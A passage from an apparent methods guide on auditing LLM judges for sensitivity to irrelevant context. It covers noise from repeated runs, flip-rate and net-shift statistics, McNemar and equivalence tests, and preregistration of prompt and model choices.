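Catching a planted error shows that the judge reads the answer, but not that it can use the context it needs. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that tests this second ability. Each of its 2,000 items has a source text and two responses, which either answer a question from the source or summarise it. The judge first checks whether a refusal to answer is justified, then compares the responses on faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness, in that order. An item counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

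The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It chose correctly 96% of the time when the source contained the answer and one response wrongly refused to give it, but only 48% of the time when the source did not contain the answer and refusing was right. On questions where the responses differed in conciseness, it scored 15%, which is worse than guessing and suggests a consistent preference for longer text. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations that six of the judges gave for their correct choices. Counting only the choices made for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average.

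These models are now old, and current ones may do better. Still, misusing relevant context is the opposite fault to leakage, and an auditor who tests only for leakage could choose a judge that ignores the source text as well as the irrelevant context. To guard against this, the auditor runs a second positive control, changing a relevant fact in the source, leaving the answer alone, and checking that the verdict changes.

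### Balance labels, order and timing

Counterbalancing means using every arrangement of the test equally often, so that a preference for one arrangement cancels out. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this with labels by showing each pair of responses twice, once with label A on the first response and B on the second, and once with the labels swapped. Both versions contain the same words in the same format, so the added text can't explain a difference between them. Swapping the order of the responses as well gives four prompts per pair. This four-prompt design is the safest for pairwise judges because it separates a preference for a label from a preference for a position.

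The letters that stand for verdicts also need balancing. In one of Zhu and Zhang's early tests, the model replied A or B to say whether a solution was correct. Swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse its ranking of the solutions. The median rank correlation was −0.63, while a stable judge's would have been close to 1. They fixed most of the problem by asking each question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, and averaging the results.

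A grader can be less stable on some days than on others. If all the control prompts run on Monday and all the cued ones on Tuesday, a change in the service can look like leakage. Mixing the control and cued prompts in random order prevents this.

### Choose the test items

Including more borderline answers makes a test more sensitive, but it exaggerates how often a cue would change verdicts in ordinary use. Half of the main sample that Weng and colleagues drew from one benchmark consisted of ambiguous cases, which human reviewers labelled differently under strict and lenient standards. Only about 10% of the cases in the full benchmark are ambiguous. If a cue flipped 20% of ambiguous verdicts and 2% of clear ones, it would flip 11% of verdicts in a sample split equally between the two, but 3.8% in a sample with 10% ambiguous cases.

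Clear cases still belong in the test. When Weng and colleagues reworded a policy without changing its meaning, they found extra flips on clear cases for all four of their main judges. For two of the judges, the rate was about the same as in the whole sample. Rewording differs from adding irrelevant context, but the result is a reason not to assume that clear verdicts are safe. An auditor can use a borderline set to test whether a cue has any effect and a random sample of real traffic to estimate how much it matters. If only the borderline set is available, the auditor can weight the results by how common such items are in real traffic.

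### Send identical prompts twice

The last step is to measure how often the verdict changes when the prompt doesn't. The auditor sends each control prompt at least twice, at the same settings that the grader uses in practice, and counts the items with different verdicts. This share is the rerun flip rate. If an item passes with probability p, two runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If an item passes 95% of the time, two runs of the grader will give it different verdicts about 10% of the time. For an item that passes half the time, that rises to 50%.

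Zhu and Zhang's September 2026 study shows how large this noise can be. They wanted to know whether a model could tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer would be correct. They first set reliability standards for the model, and it failed them twice. The study is known for its 52,988 request attempts, but the two failures rest on much smaller samples of 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

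In the first test, the model estimated the probability that each solution in a group of four was correct, then repeated the estimates in the same session. The median rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.400, below the required 0.90. The estimates typically changed by less than 0.01, but the median gap between the two closest solutions in a group was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even these small changes could reorder them.

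In the second test, a judge ranked ten solutions, and the researchers resent the identical requests a day later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, short of the required 99. In later tests, median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80% between runs on different days, so the delay did not cause the mismatches. Results were similar across four providers, with medians from 74% to 88%.

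The 78% figure overstates the noise to expect from most graders. Ranking ten solutions involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and a single swap changes the ranking. The judge's top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and about 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons were unchanged. The first test was also close to a worst case, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge. In about 84% of their tasks, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to the noise in a typical pass-or-fail grader, but better evidence that an auditor should measure noise before deciding what counts as a reliable result. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither standard could be met.

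### Where the noise comes from

Even at a temperature of 0, the same prompt can give different verdicts because shared servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round after each step. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

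Zhu and Zhang tested this explanation by running a model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Repeated rankings differed 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy use can produce about as much noise as they saw at commercial providers, but the test doesn't prove that batching causes the noise at those providers. If batching were the full explanation, the software should have prevented most of the increase.

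An auditor also can't rely on the identifying details that providers return with each reply. DeepSeek's service reported the same version code throughout Zhu and Zhang's test, but repeated rankings matched only 88% of the time.

### How noise varies between judges

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured noise on standard benchmarks by running four judges ten times each at a temperature of 0. For pairwise verdicts, the rerun flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5%. Most of its verdicts were the same in every run, but on the items where the verdict did change, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. An auditor therefore can't use one judge's noise figure for another, even if both come from the same developer.

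These rates may be too low. A service sometimes stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, which makes the judge look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless code to each prompt so that no two are identical. The random codes in Inspect's template would also make each prompt unique.

A noisy judge can still produce stable averages. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini picked the same top five models in all ten runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The average scores were steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other. Averages are not always stable, though. Ayyagari's two Claude Sonnet judges often changed their top three or top five between runs.

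In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran more repeats on fewer items. Two older OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question. The rerun flip rate is a different measure, and would be between 13.6% and 23.5% if there were no ties. Because the order of the answers changed at random between trials, the 13.6% includes any effect of answer order as well as the judges' own noise.

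Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and the noise was concentrated in about half of the questions. On 15 of them, an average of 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. If a tenth of ordinary comparisons were as close as those 15, the overall figure would be about 5%. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of verdicts against the majority to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Repeating the comparison also helped, but it took 11 trials for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average, and 11 were not enough on the closest questions.

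### Separate the cue's effect from the noise

The simplest correction is to subtract the rerun flip rate from the flip rate with the cue. In Weng and colleagues' results, this reverses which model looks more sensitive to a reworded policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after the rewording and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4%, but on identical prompts they changed 6.8% and 0.7%. The excess was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, which could be chance, and 3.6 points for Claude Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini also produced the 10.5% of verdicts that changed when irrelevant details were added to the policy, so most of those changes were probably noise.

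Subtracting the grader's own disagreement rate from the flip rate works only if both are measured with the same number of runs. For an item that passes 80% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, while a single run and a majority of three disagree 26% of the time. Subtracting 32% from a flip rate measured by comparing a single run with a majority of three would underestimate the leakage.

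Taking a majority reduces noise but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues judged each item three times without the cue and three times with it, then counted how many majority verdicts changed from correct to wrong when the cue was added. If a judge gets an item right 60% of the time, a second majority of three will be wrong about 35% of the time even without the cue. A third set of three runs, again without the cue, would show how many such changes to expect by chance.

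The auditor should decide how to handle unreadable replies before looking at the results. In Weng and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash often returned badly formatted verdicts. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% with those items excluded and 26.6% with each counted as a flip.

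## Computing the size of the effect and its uncertainty

An auditor who has graded the same answers with and without a cue needs a number for how much the verdicts changed and a range that probably contains the true change. Auditors use several measures of change, and these can lead to very different conclusions about the same data.

### One invented audit

All the figures in this example are invented. A judge grades 400 answers as pass or fail, once with matched filler in the prompt and once with a note that an expert wrote the answer.

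| | Pass with expert label | Fail with expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with filler | 220 | 12 |
| Fail with filler | 36 | 132 |

The label raises the pass rate from 58% to 64%. If n is the number of answers, U the number that go up from fail to pass, and D the number that go down from pass to fail, then

net shift S = (U − D) / n = (36 − 12) / 400 = +6 points

flip rate F = (U + D) / n = (36 + 12) / 400 = 12%

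The auditor also sends the filler prompts a second time, and 7% of the verdicts change. Subtracting this gives the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = F − rerun flip rate = 12% − 7% = 5 points

The net shift doesn't need this correction. Random changes between pass and fail are equally likely in either direction, so they cancel out on average, though they make the estimate less precise.

To find out whether the label made the judge worse, the auditor needs a record of the correct verdicts. Suppose that 28 of the 48 flips went from right to wrong and the other 20 from wrong to right. Then

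change in accuracy = (20 − 28) / 400 = −2 points

Reporting only the 28 harmful flips (7% of all answers) would overstate the effect of the irrelevant context, because rerunning the judge without that context also turns some right verdicts into wrong ones.

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the standard deviation with filler is 0.49, so Cohen's d is 0.06 / 0.49 = 0.12, far below a medium effect.

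### When the measures disagree

Flips can be common even when the net shift is close to zero. Compressed models, which developers store at lower numerical precision to reduce running costs, provide good evidence of this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that went from right to wrong or the reverse was 12%. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. In the most extreme of these, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

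The flip rate is also a poor guide to the net shift. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested two ways of compressing Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Both flipped about 9% of the results, but one left accuracy within 0.05 points of the original, while the other lowered it by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues conclude that auditors should test the balance of the flips, not their number, since rerunning the original model flipped 1.3% of the results. That is good advice when only an average matters, as in a benchmark ranking. But the number of flips matters when each decision affects a different person. If a safety classifier wrongly blocks one person's message, wrongly letting someone else's through doesn't correct the first error.

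Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out. An expert label might raise the grades of weak answers and lower those of strong ones, perhaps because the judge applies a higher standard to experts. The auditor would then need to report the two groups separately.

Excess flips have a less obvious weakness. In the invented audit they come to 5 points, which is less than the net shift of 6. That would be impossible if they counted the answers that the label affected. Suppose an answer passes with probability p with filler and p′ with the label. Its expected contribution to the excess flip rate is

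(p′ − p)(1 − 2p)

An answer whose chance of passing rises from 50% to 90% contributes nothing, because its verdict flips between runs half the time whether or not the second run has the label. Rerunning the cued prompts as well, and subtracting the average of the two rerun flip rates, fixes this. The result estimates the average of (p′ − p)², which is zero only if the label changes no answer's chance of passing. If the cued prompts in the example also flip 7% of the time, the result is 0.05. Its square root is 0.22, so the root-mean-square change in an answer's chance of passing is 22 percentage points. This is much larger than the net shift because changes in opposite directions don't cancel and large changes count for more.

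Cohen's d can make a trivial change look enormous when scores barely vary. If a judge gives almost every answer 8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise of 0.1 points is a d of 1. For a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, the same rise is a d of 0.05. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of d above 30 from a comparison with three runs per condition, because the runs barely differed, and cautions against reading them as ordinary effect sizes. Values of d for language models are therefore not comparable with those from priming research on people, whose ratings vary much more.

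Ratios have the same problem. In the experiment where Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, the odds of a changed verdict rose about 14-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4-fold for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Haiku's increase looks so much larger mainly because it almost never changed its verdict on a rerun. It is safest to report the net shift and the flip rates in their original units, and to give d only alongside the standard deviation used to calculate it.

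### McNemar's test and the confidence interval

In the invented audit, 36 answers went up and 12 went down. McNemar's test shows how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. The 352 answers whose verdicts stayed the same don't enter into it. If the label had no effect, each of the 48 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(U − D)² / (U + D) = 24² / 48 = 12.0

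Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.0 or more about once in 2,000 audits.

The test has several versions, and the choice matters when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The plain formula gives a p-value of 0.034, while the "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, gives 0.070. In the 9,595 scenarios they tested, the exact version was far too cautious. The plain formula's false alarm rate sometimes exceeded the nominal 5%, but never went above 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p version, which stayed within 5% in every scenario and detected real effects almost as well as the plain formula.

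A confidence interval is more useful than a test result because it shows how large the effect could be. It depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

standard error = √((F − S²) / n) = √((0.12 − 0.0036) / 400) = 1.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 2.7 to 9.3 points. For a judge that gives scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the score changes, divided by √n.

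This calculation pairs the two grades the judge gave each answer. An auditor who compared the two pass rates as if they came from different sets of answers would get a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval from −0.7 to 12.7, and would miss the effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it requires no extra data.

### Why related answers and repeated calls are not independent evidence

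So far the calculation has assumed that the 400 answers are independent. Suppose instead that they are ten answers to each of 40 questions. A judge may rely on the expert label more when it can't solve the question itself, so answers to the same question tend to shift together. If the correlation between their shifts is ρ and there are m answers per question, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

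design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, from 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the interval widens to between 0.4 and 11.6 points. The 400 answers carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. Dividing McNemar's statistic by the design effect lowers it from 12.0 to about 4.3, so the evidence goes from strong to borderline.

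Corrections of this size are realistic. Miller calculated standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. These are correlations between scores. Correlations between shifts could be lower, so an auditor should estimate those from the audit's own data.

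A simple way to do this is to resample whole questions. The auditor draws 40 questions at random from the 40, allowing repeats, keeps all ten answers to each, and recalculates the net shift. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The same method works for flip rates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used it on 30 questions with six paraphrases each, treating the 180 paraphrases as 30 independent units.

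Repeated calls to the judge are the most tempting source of false precision because they cost so little. If the auditor in the example graded each answer ten times under each condition and entered all 4,000 pairs into McNemar's formula, the statistic would rise from 12 to about 120, even though no answers were added. The auditor should first average the ten verdicts for each answer under each condition. Averaging removes some of the judge's own noise, but it can't show how the label would affect other answers.

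Repeating calls on each question soon stops helping much, as one of Miller's calculations shows. With 198 questions and one call per question, the smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten calls per question lower this to 7.5 points. Using the same number of calls on ten times as many questions would lower it to about 4.2 points.

Calling one model many times is no substitute for testing many models. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises that a study of fewer than about five independent models should describe those models and not generalise to others.

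### The largest of many effects is usually an overestimate

Now suppose the auditor tested 20 cues and reports the expert label because it had the largest effect. Even if no cue had any effect, the 20 estimates would vary around zero by chance. If the estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 2.9 points, the largest upward shift would be about 5 points on average, and the largest shift in either direction about 6. A 6-point shift is therefore fair evidence of leakage if the auditor tested only that cue, but it is about what chance would produce as the largest of 20.

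Reporting only significant results has a similar effect, as it did in social priming. With the same standard error, an estimate must reach 5.6 points to be significant. If the true shift is 2 points, any significant upward estimate is at least 2.8 times the true shift.

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms. Under Holm's method, the smallest of 20 p-values must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The expert label would pass if the 400 answers were independent, but not if they came from 40 questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every comparison in an audit, including those the user might prefer to omit. Kübler and colleagues use simulation instead. They generate many sets of results in which every flip is a coin toss, record the largest effect in each set, and check how often it matches or exceeds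 the one they observed.

These corrections adjust the p-value but leave the estimate too large. The best remedy is to retest the chosen cue on new answers. Kaplan did this in a study of whether training a model on harmful medical advice changes its behaviour elsewhere. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, self-interest showed one of the two clearest shifts, about 18 points. On newly written questions, the shift was 12 points. The first estimate was so imprecise (about 7 to 30 points) that the drop may be partly luck, but an effect selected for its size can be expected to shrink somewhat when retested.

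### How many items an audit needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a net shift S at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (F − S²) / S²

independent items. With a flip rate of 12% and a shift of 2 points, this is 7.85 × 0.1196 / 0.0004, or about 2,350. If the answers come in groups of ten with the correlation used above, the auditor must multiply by the design effect, which gives about 6,600 answers to 660 questions. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many items. In the other direction, an audit of 200 independent answers with this flip rate can reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points.

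The formula includes the flip rate because flips in opposite directions still add uncertainty, even when they cancel out. A noisy judge therefore needs a larger audit than a stable one, even if the cue affects both equally. When a judge gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, the auditor can often reduce the noise by recording the probability it assigns to "pass" instead of the verdict. Miller recommends this, but advises against lowering the temperature just to make results look steadier, since that changes the model's behaviour and can bias the average.

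An auditor can also run fewer items by leaving out those whose result stays the same across repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a test of about 12,000 questions and removed those whose result never changed. This nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. An auditor who does this must convert the results back to the full set before reporting them, because removing stable items raises both the flip rate and the net shift.

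### Making "no leakage" a testable claim

A non-significant result doesn't show that a cue has no effect, since an audit of only ten answers would rarely detect one even if it existed. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend equivalence testing, a method long used in drug regulation. It can show that any effect is too small to matter, although no audit can prove that the effect is exactly zero.

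The auditor first declares an equivalence margin, say 2 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains this standard procedure for psychologists. One test checks whether the data rule out a shift of +2 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a shift of −2 points or lower. If both succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can declare equivalence. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

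Here are some possible results with a margin of ±2 points. The third comes from the invented audit with independent answers, and the fourth comes from the same audit with answers to 40 questions.

| 90% interval for the net shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to 0.9 | Any net shift is too small to matter |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | The cue has an effect, but too small to matter |
| 3.2 to 8.8 | The effect is large enough to matter |
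| 1.3 to 10.7 | The cue has an effect, which may or may not matter |
| −2.5 to 4.0 | Inconclusive |

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the method to a judge's verdicts on whether several systems' outputs met 635 rules, with an equivalence margin of ±5 points. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, but the best system built on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of ±12 points to count as equivalent. Each system ran only once, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

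Equivalence tests with a margin set in advance are rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Without one, an auditor can only report how large an effect the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results and calls the figures exclusion bounds, not proof of equivalence. The distinction matters because anyone who has already seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

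Showing equivalence takes slightly more items than detecting a shift as large as the margin. For an 80% chance of success when the true shift is zero, the number is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × F / margin²

which gives about 2,570 independent items for a margin of 2 points and a flip rate of 12%. Singh's published tables use 0.84 in place of 1.282. That allows each of the two tests to fail 20% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is only 60%. If the true shift is 1 point, the audit needs about 7,400 items, because there is less room between the shift and the edge of the margin. With 400 answers and the same flip rate, no result could establish equivalence within 2 points, since the 90% interval would be nearly 3 points wide on each side even around an estimate of zero.

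Even when the net shift is inside the margin, irrelevant context can flip individual verdicts in opposite directions that cancel out. To claim that a grader doesn't leak, an auditor also needs a margin for excess flips, which are those beyond the number expected from rerunning both prompts unchanged.

### Setting the margin from the decision at stake

Graders have no standard margin like the one regulators use for generic drugs, where the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's level in the body to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. So an auditor has to work out how large a shift would change what someone does with the verdicts.

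If a benchmark ranks two models 3 points apart and the cue appears only with one model's answers, a shift of 3 points could reverse the ranking. With a margin of 1.5 points, leakage would account for at most half of the gap. If the cue appears with both models' answers, only the difference between the two shifts can change the ranking. For models only 0.3 points apart, testing a margin equal to the gap would take more than 100,000 items, so it makes more sense to call them tied.

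A pass threshold can similarly be used to set the margin. If a model must pass 90% of its tests for release and it passes 92%, a shift of just over 2 points would have changed the decision. The auditor should set the margin before seeing the model's score, to avoid the temptation to choose one that the audit can meet. For a reward model, the margin can be based on how score differences translate into preference probabilities. Increasing the score of one of two evenly matched answers by 0.1 points raises its chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%, which might be acceptable in a single comparison but not in training that rewards the same cue thousands of times.

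Safety classifiers need unequal limits, because letting a dangerous request through usually does more harm than blocking a harmless one. The auditor might accept a 2-point rise in harmless requests blocked but only a 0.2-point rise in dangerous requests allowed. The auditor needs to test harmless and dangerous requests separately, because the two kinds of error could cancel out in a mixed sample.

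Before running their test, Weng and colleagues decided to count an excess flip rate as practically significant only if it exceeded 5 points. When they reworded the policy, three of their four main judges had excess flip rates significantly above zero, but only Gemini 3 Flash's exceeded 5 points. We can conclude that a judge's true rate is below 5 points only if the upper end of the interval, and not just the estimate, is below 5 points.

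## Registering the plan in advance and testing across prompts and models

Setting an equivalence margin in advance fixes only one of the choices that affect an audit's result. The result also depends on the prompt's wording, the model, the temperature, the parser (the rule that turns a reply into a verdict) and the exclusions. An auditor can change any of these in minutes, and readers usually see only the final combination.

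### How unreported choices create or hide an effect

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an expert label raises grades, and can choose from four wordings of the label, three judges, two temperatures, two parsers and two exclusion rules. That makes 96 specifications, and a careful researcher could defend any of them. If the label has no effect and the auditor tries 20 specifications that give independent results, the chance that at least one is significant is

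1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Specifications that share answers and models aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still be well above 5%.

None of this requires dishonesty. An auditor whose first prompt shows no effect may reasonably wonder whether the label was too easy to miss, and move it somewhere more prominent. If the first prompt had shown an effect, the same auditor would probably have stopped there.

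The same freedom can hide leakage, which is the greater temptation for a company auditing its own grader. A higher temperature adds noise, which can widen the confidence interval until it includes zero. Dropping every answer whose written justification mentions the label removes the cases where the label most obviously mattered. Even trivial formatting can change the results, and Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgments changed when "Case 1" became "(A)".

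### One question, 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far such choices can move a result. The example is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. People who first consider whether a river is longer than 3,000 miles give higher estimates of its length than people who first consider 1,000 miles. The usual measure is

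anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the two groups estimate 2,300 and 1,500 miles, the index is 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and a negative index means estimates moved away from it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

Vaccaro tested language models with every combination of these choices:

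| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | In a comparison question, embedded in the text, or incidental |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Kept or removed |

The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved in the opposite direction to the anchors, to above 1.0, where estimates moved further than the anchors did. A researcher who chose which results to report could conclude that models anchor as people do, more than people do, not at all, or in reverse. The researcher could even report "consistent" anchoring in three models, since there are 84 ways to pick three of the nine.

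A specification curve plots the result of every specification as one point, sorted from lowest to highest, and a panel underneath often marks the choices behind each point. The useful features to check are the middle of the curve, the share of points on each side of zero, and whether the points for any one choice cluster at an end. If an expert label raises the pass rate by about 8 points in every specification with one judge and by about 0 with two others, the curve has a long flat stretch followed by a step, and the finding applies only to that judge.

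The slope of the curve is little evidence of an effect, because sorted results always rise from left to right. With 2,430 independent estimates and no effect, chance would put the ends of the curve about 3.5 standard errors below and above zero. To see what chance would produce in a particular audit, the auditor can pick answers at random, swap their cue and control verdicts in every specification, and redraw the curve. After repeating this a thousand times, the auditor can check whether the real curve's median is more extreme than nearly all of the shuffled curves' medians.

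Vaccaro reports the range of results but not what share fell in each direction, so a few extreme specifications could account for both ends. Some of the spread must also come from real differences between models and questions rather than from the researcher's arbitrary choices. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor. The simulation is good evidence that a single specification can mislead, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

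### What a registration has to fix

Psychologists responded to the same problem with preregistration, and Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI models. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapt the eight fields of AsPredicted, a website for registering studies. Here is how an auditor could combine the two for a test of an expert label:

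| AsPredicted field | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No verdicts on the test items so far |
| Hypothesis | The label raises the judge's pass rate; which models the claim covers |
| Dependent variable | Formulas for the net shift and excess flip rate; the parser |
| Conditions | Every prompt in full; exact model version, temperature, token limit and retry limit |
| Analyses | Statistical test, equivalence margin and correction for testing several cues |
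| Exclusions | What counts as an unreadable reply, what happens to it, and when to abandon the model |
| Sample size | Number of answers, questions and reruns; the dataset's version |
| Other | Pilot runs so far; every extra prompt and model for robustness checks; what to do if the provider retires the model |

A model's public name is too vague for the fourth field. Vaccaro asks for the dated version and the date of access or, for a downloadable model, a code that identifies the exact file. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues reran each unreadable reply once with the same settings, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded any model with more than 50% invalid replies.

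Readers need the history of pilot runs to know how much searching came before the registered test. An auditor who tried fifteen wordings before choosing one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but may have chosen one that produced an effect by chance.

Pilot runs also prevent the auditor from registering a standard that the grader can't meet. Zhu and Zhang registered such a standard, and more data would not have helped, since a simulated design with 748,000 calls passed in none of 500 attempts. They recommend running a pilot, simulating how often a good instrument would pass, and only then setting the threshold. Vaccaro's template allows this through staged plans, provided that the auditor writes down the rule for each decision first. For example, a rule might be to grade every answer three times if the pilot's rerun flip rate exceeds 10%.

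### Objections to registration

The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary. Recruiting people is expensive, which discourages psychologists from running dozens of variants, but someone testing a model has no such deterrent. Reanalysing published studies is also nearly free, yet medical researchers widely endorse registering systematic reviews. Horton's side is right that cheap runs let sceptics try other prompts themselves, but a sceptic doesn't know which prompts the auditor tried and dropped, and few reviewers have time to search for them.

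Another objection is that people can explore first and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare that data collection hasn't begun and to report their pilot history. They can lie about both, but making a false public statement is riskier than saying nothing.

Two recent studies of LLM judges show that a plan's date can be hard to prove. The seven hypotheses in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) date from 14 April 2026, before the tests of frontier models but after earlier phases of the study. They were not deposited with an outside registry, and the paper does not claim to be preregistered. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) describes an audit of 12 essay-grading models as preregistered. All 110,571 calls carry timestamps later than the plan, but the plan's date comes from records that Sunkavalli controls, and the public copy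 went online only after data collection. A digital fingerprint shows that the public copy matches the recorded plan, but not when Sunkavalli wrote it. Sunkavalli discloses all this, but depositing the plan with a registry beforehand would have given it an independent date.

Publishing code lets anyone rerun an experiment, and some machine learning researchers think that is enough. Vaccaro agrees that code should be public, but points out that it reproduces only the version of the experiment that the researcher kept. If an auditor tried 30 prompts and published one, rerunning the code would confirm the result without revealing the other 29.

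*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper by Maziarz for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, raises a harder objection. Results often depend on minor changes in design, and researchers have an incentive to register designs that differ from published ones, so careful, registered studies could end up contradicting one another. Tests of language models seem especially prone to this, since two honest teams could register different specifications from Vaccaro's 2,430 and reach opposite conclusions. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of specifications along with a rule for combining them, such as an average or the worst case. An average suits a benchmark that runs many prompts, while the worst case suits a safety classifier that has to work on every prompt.

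### Registering a test on a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues offer a stronger safeguard against registering a plan after seeing the results. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models and registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt on that model before registering.

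They evaluated the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. For example, one configuration described a diet intervention as promising, and another put ten items in each prompt. Whenever a configuration produced a false result on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

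| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on day 2 |
| Counted as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

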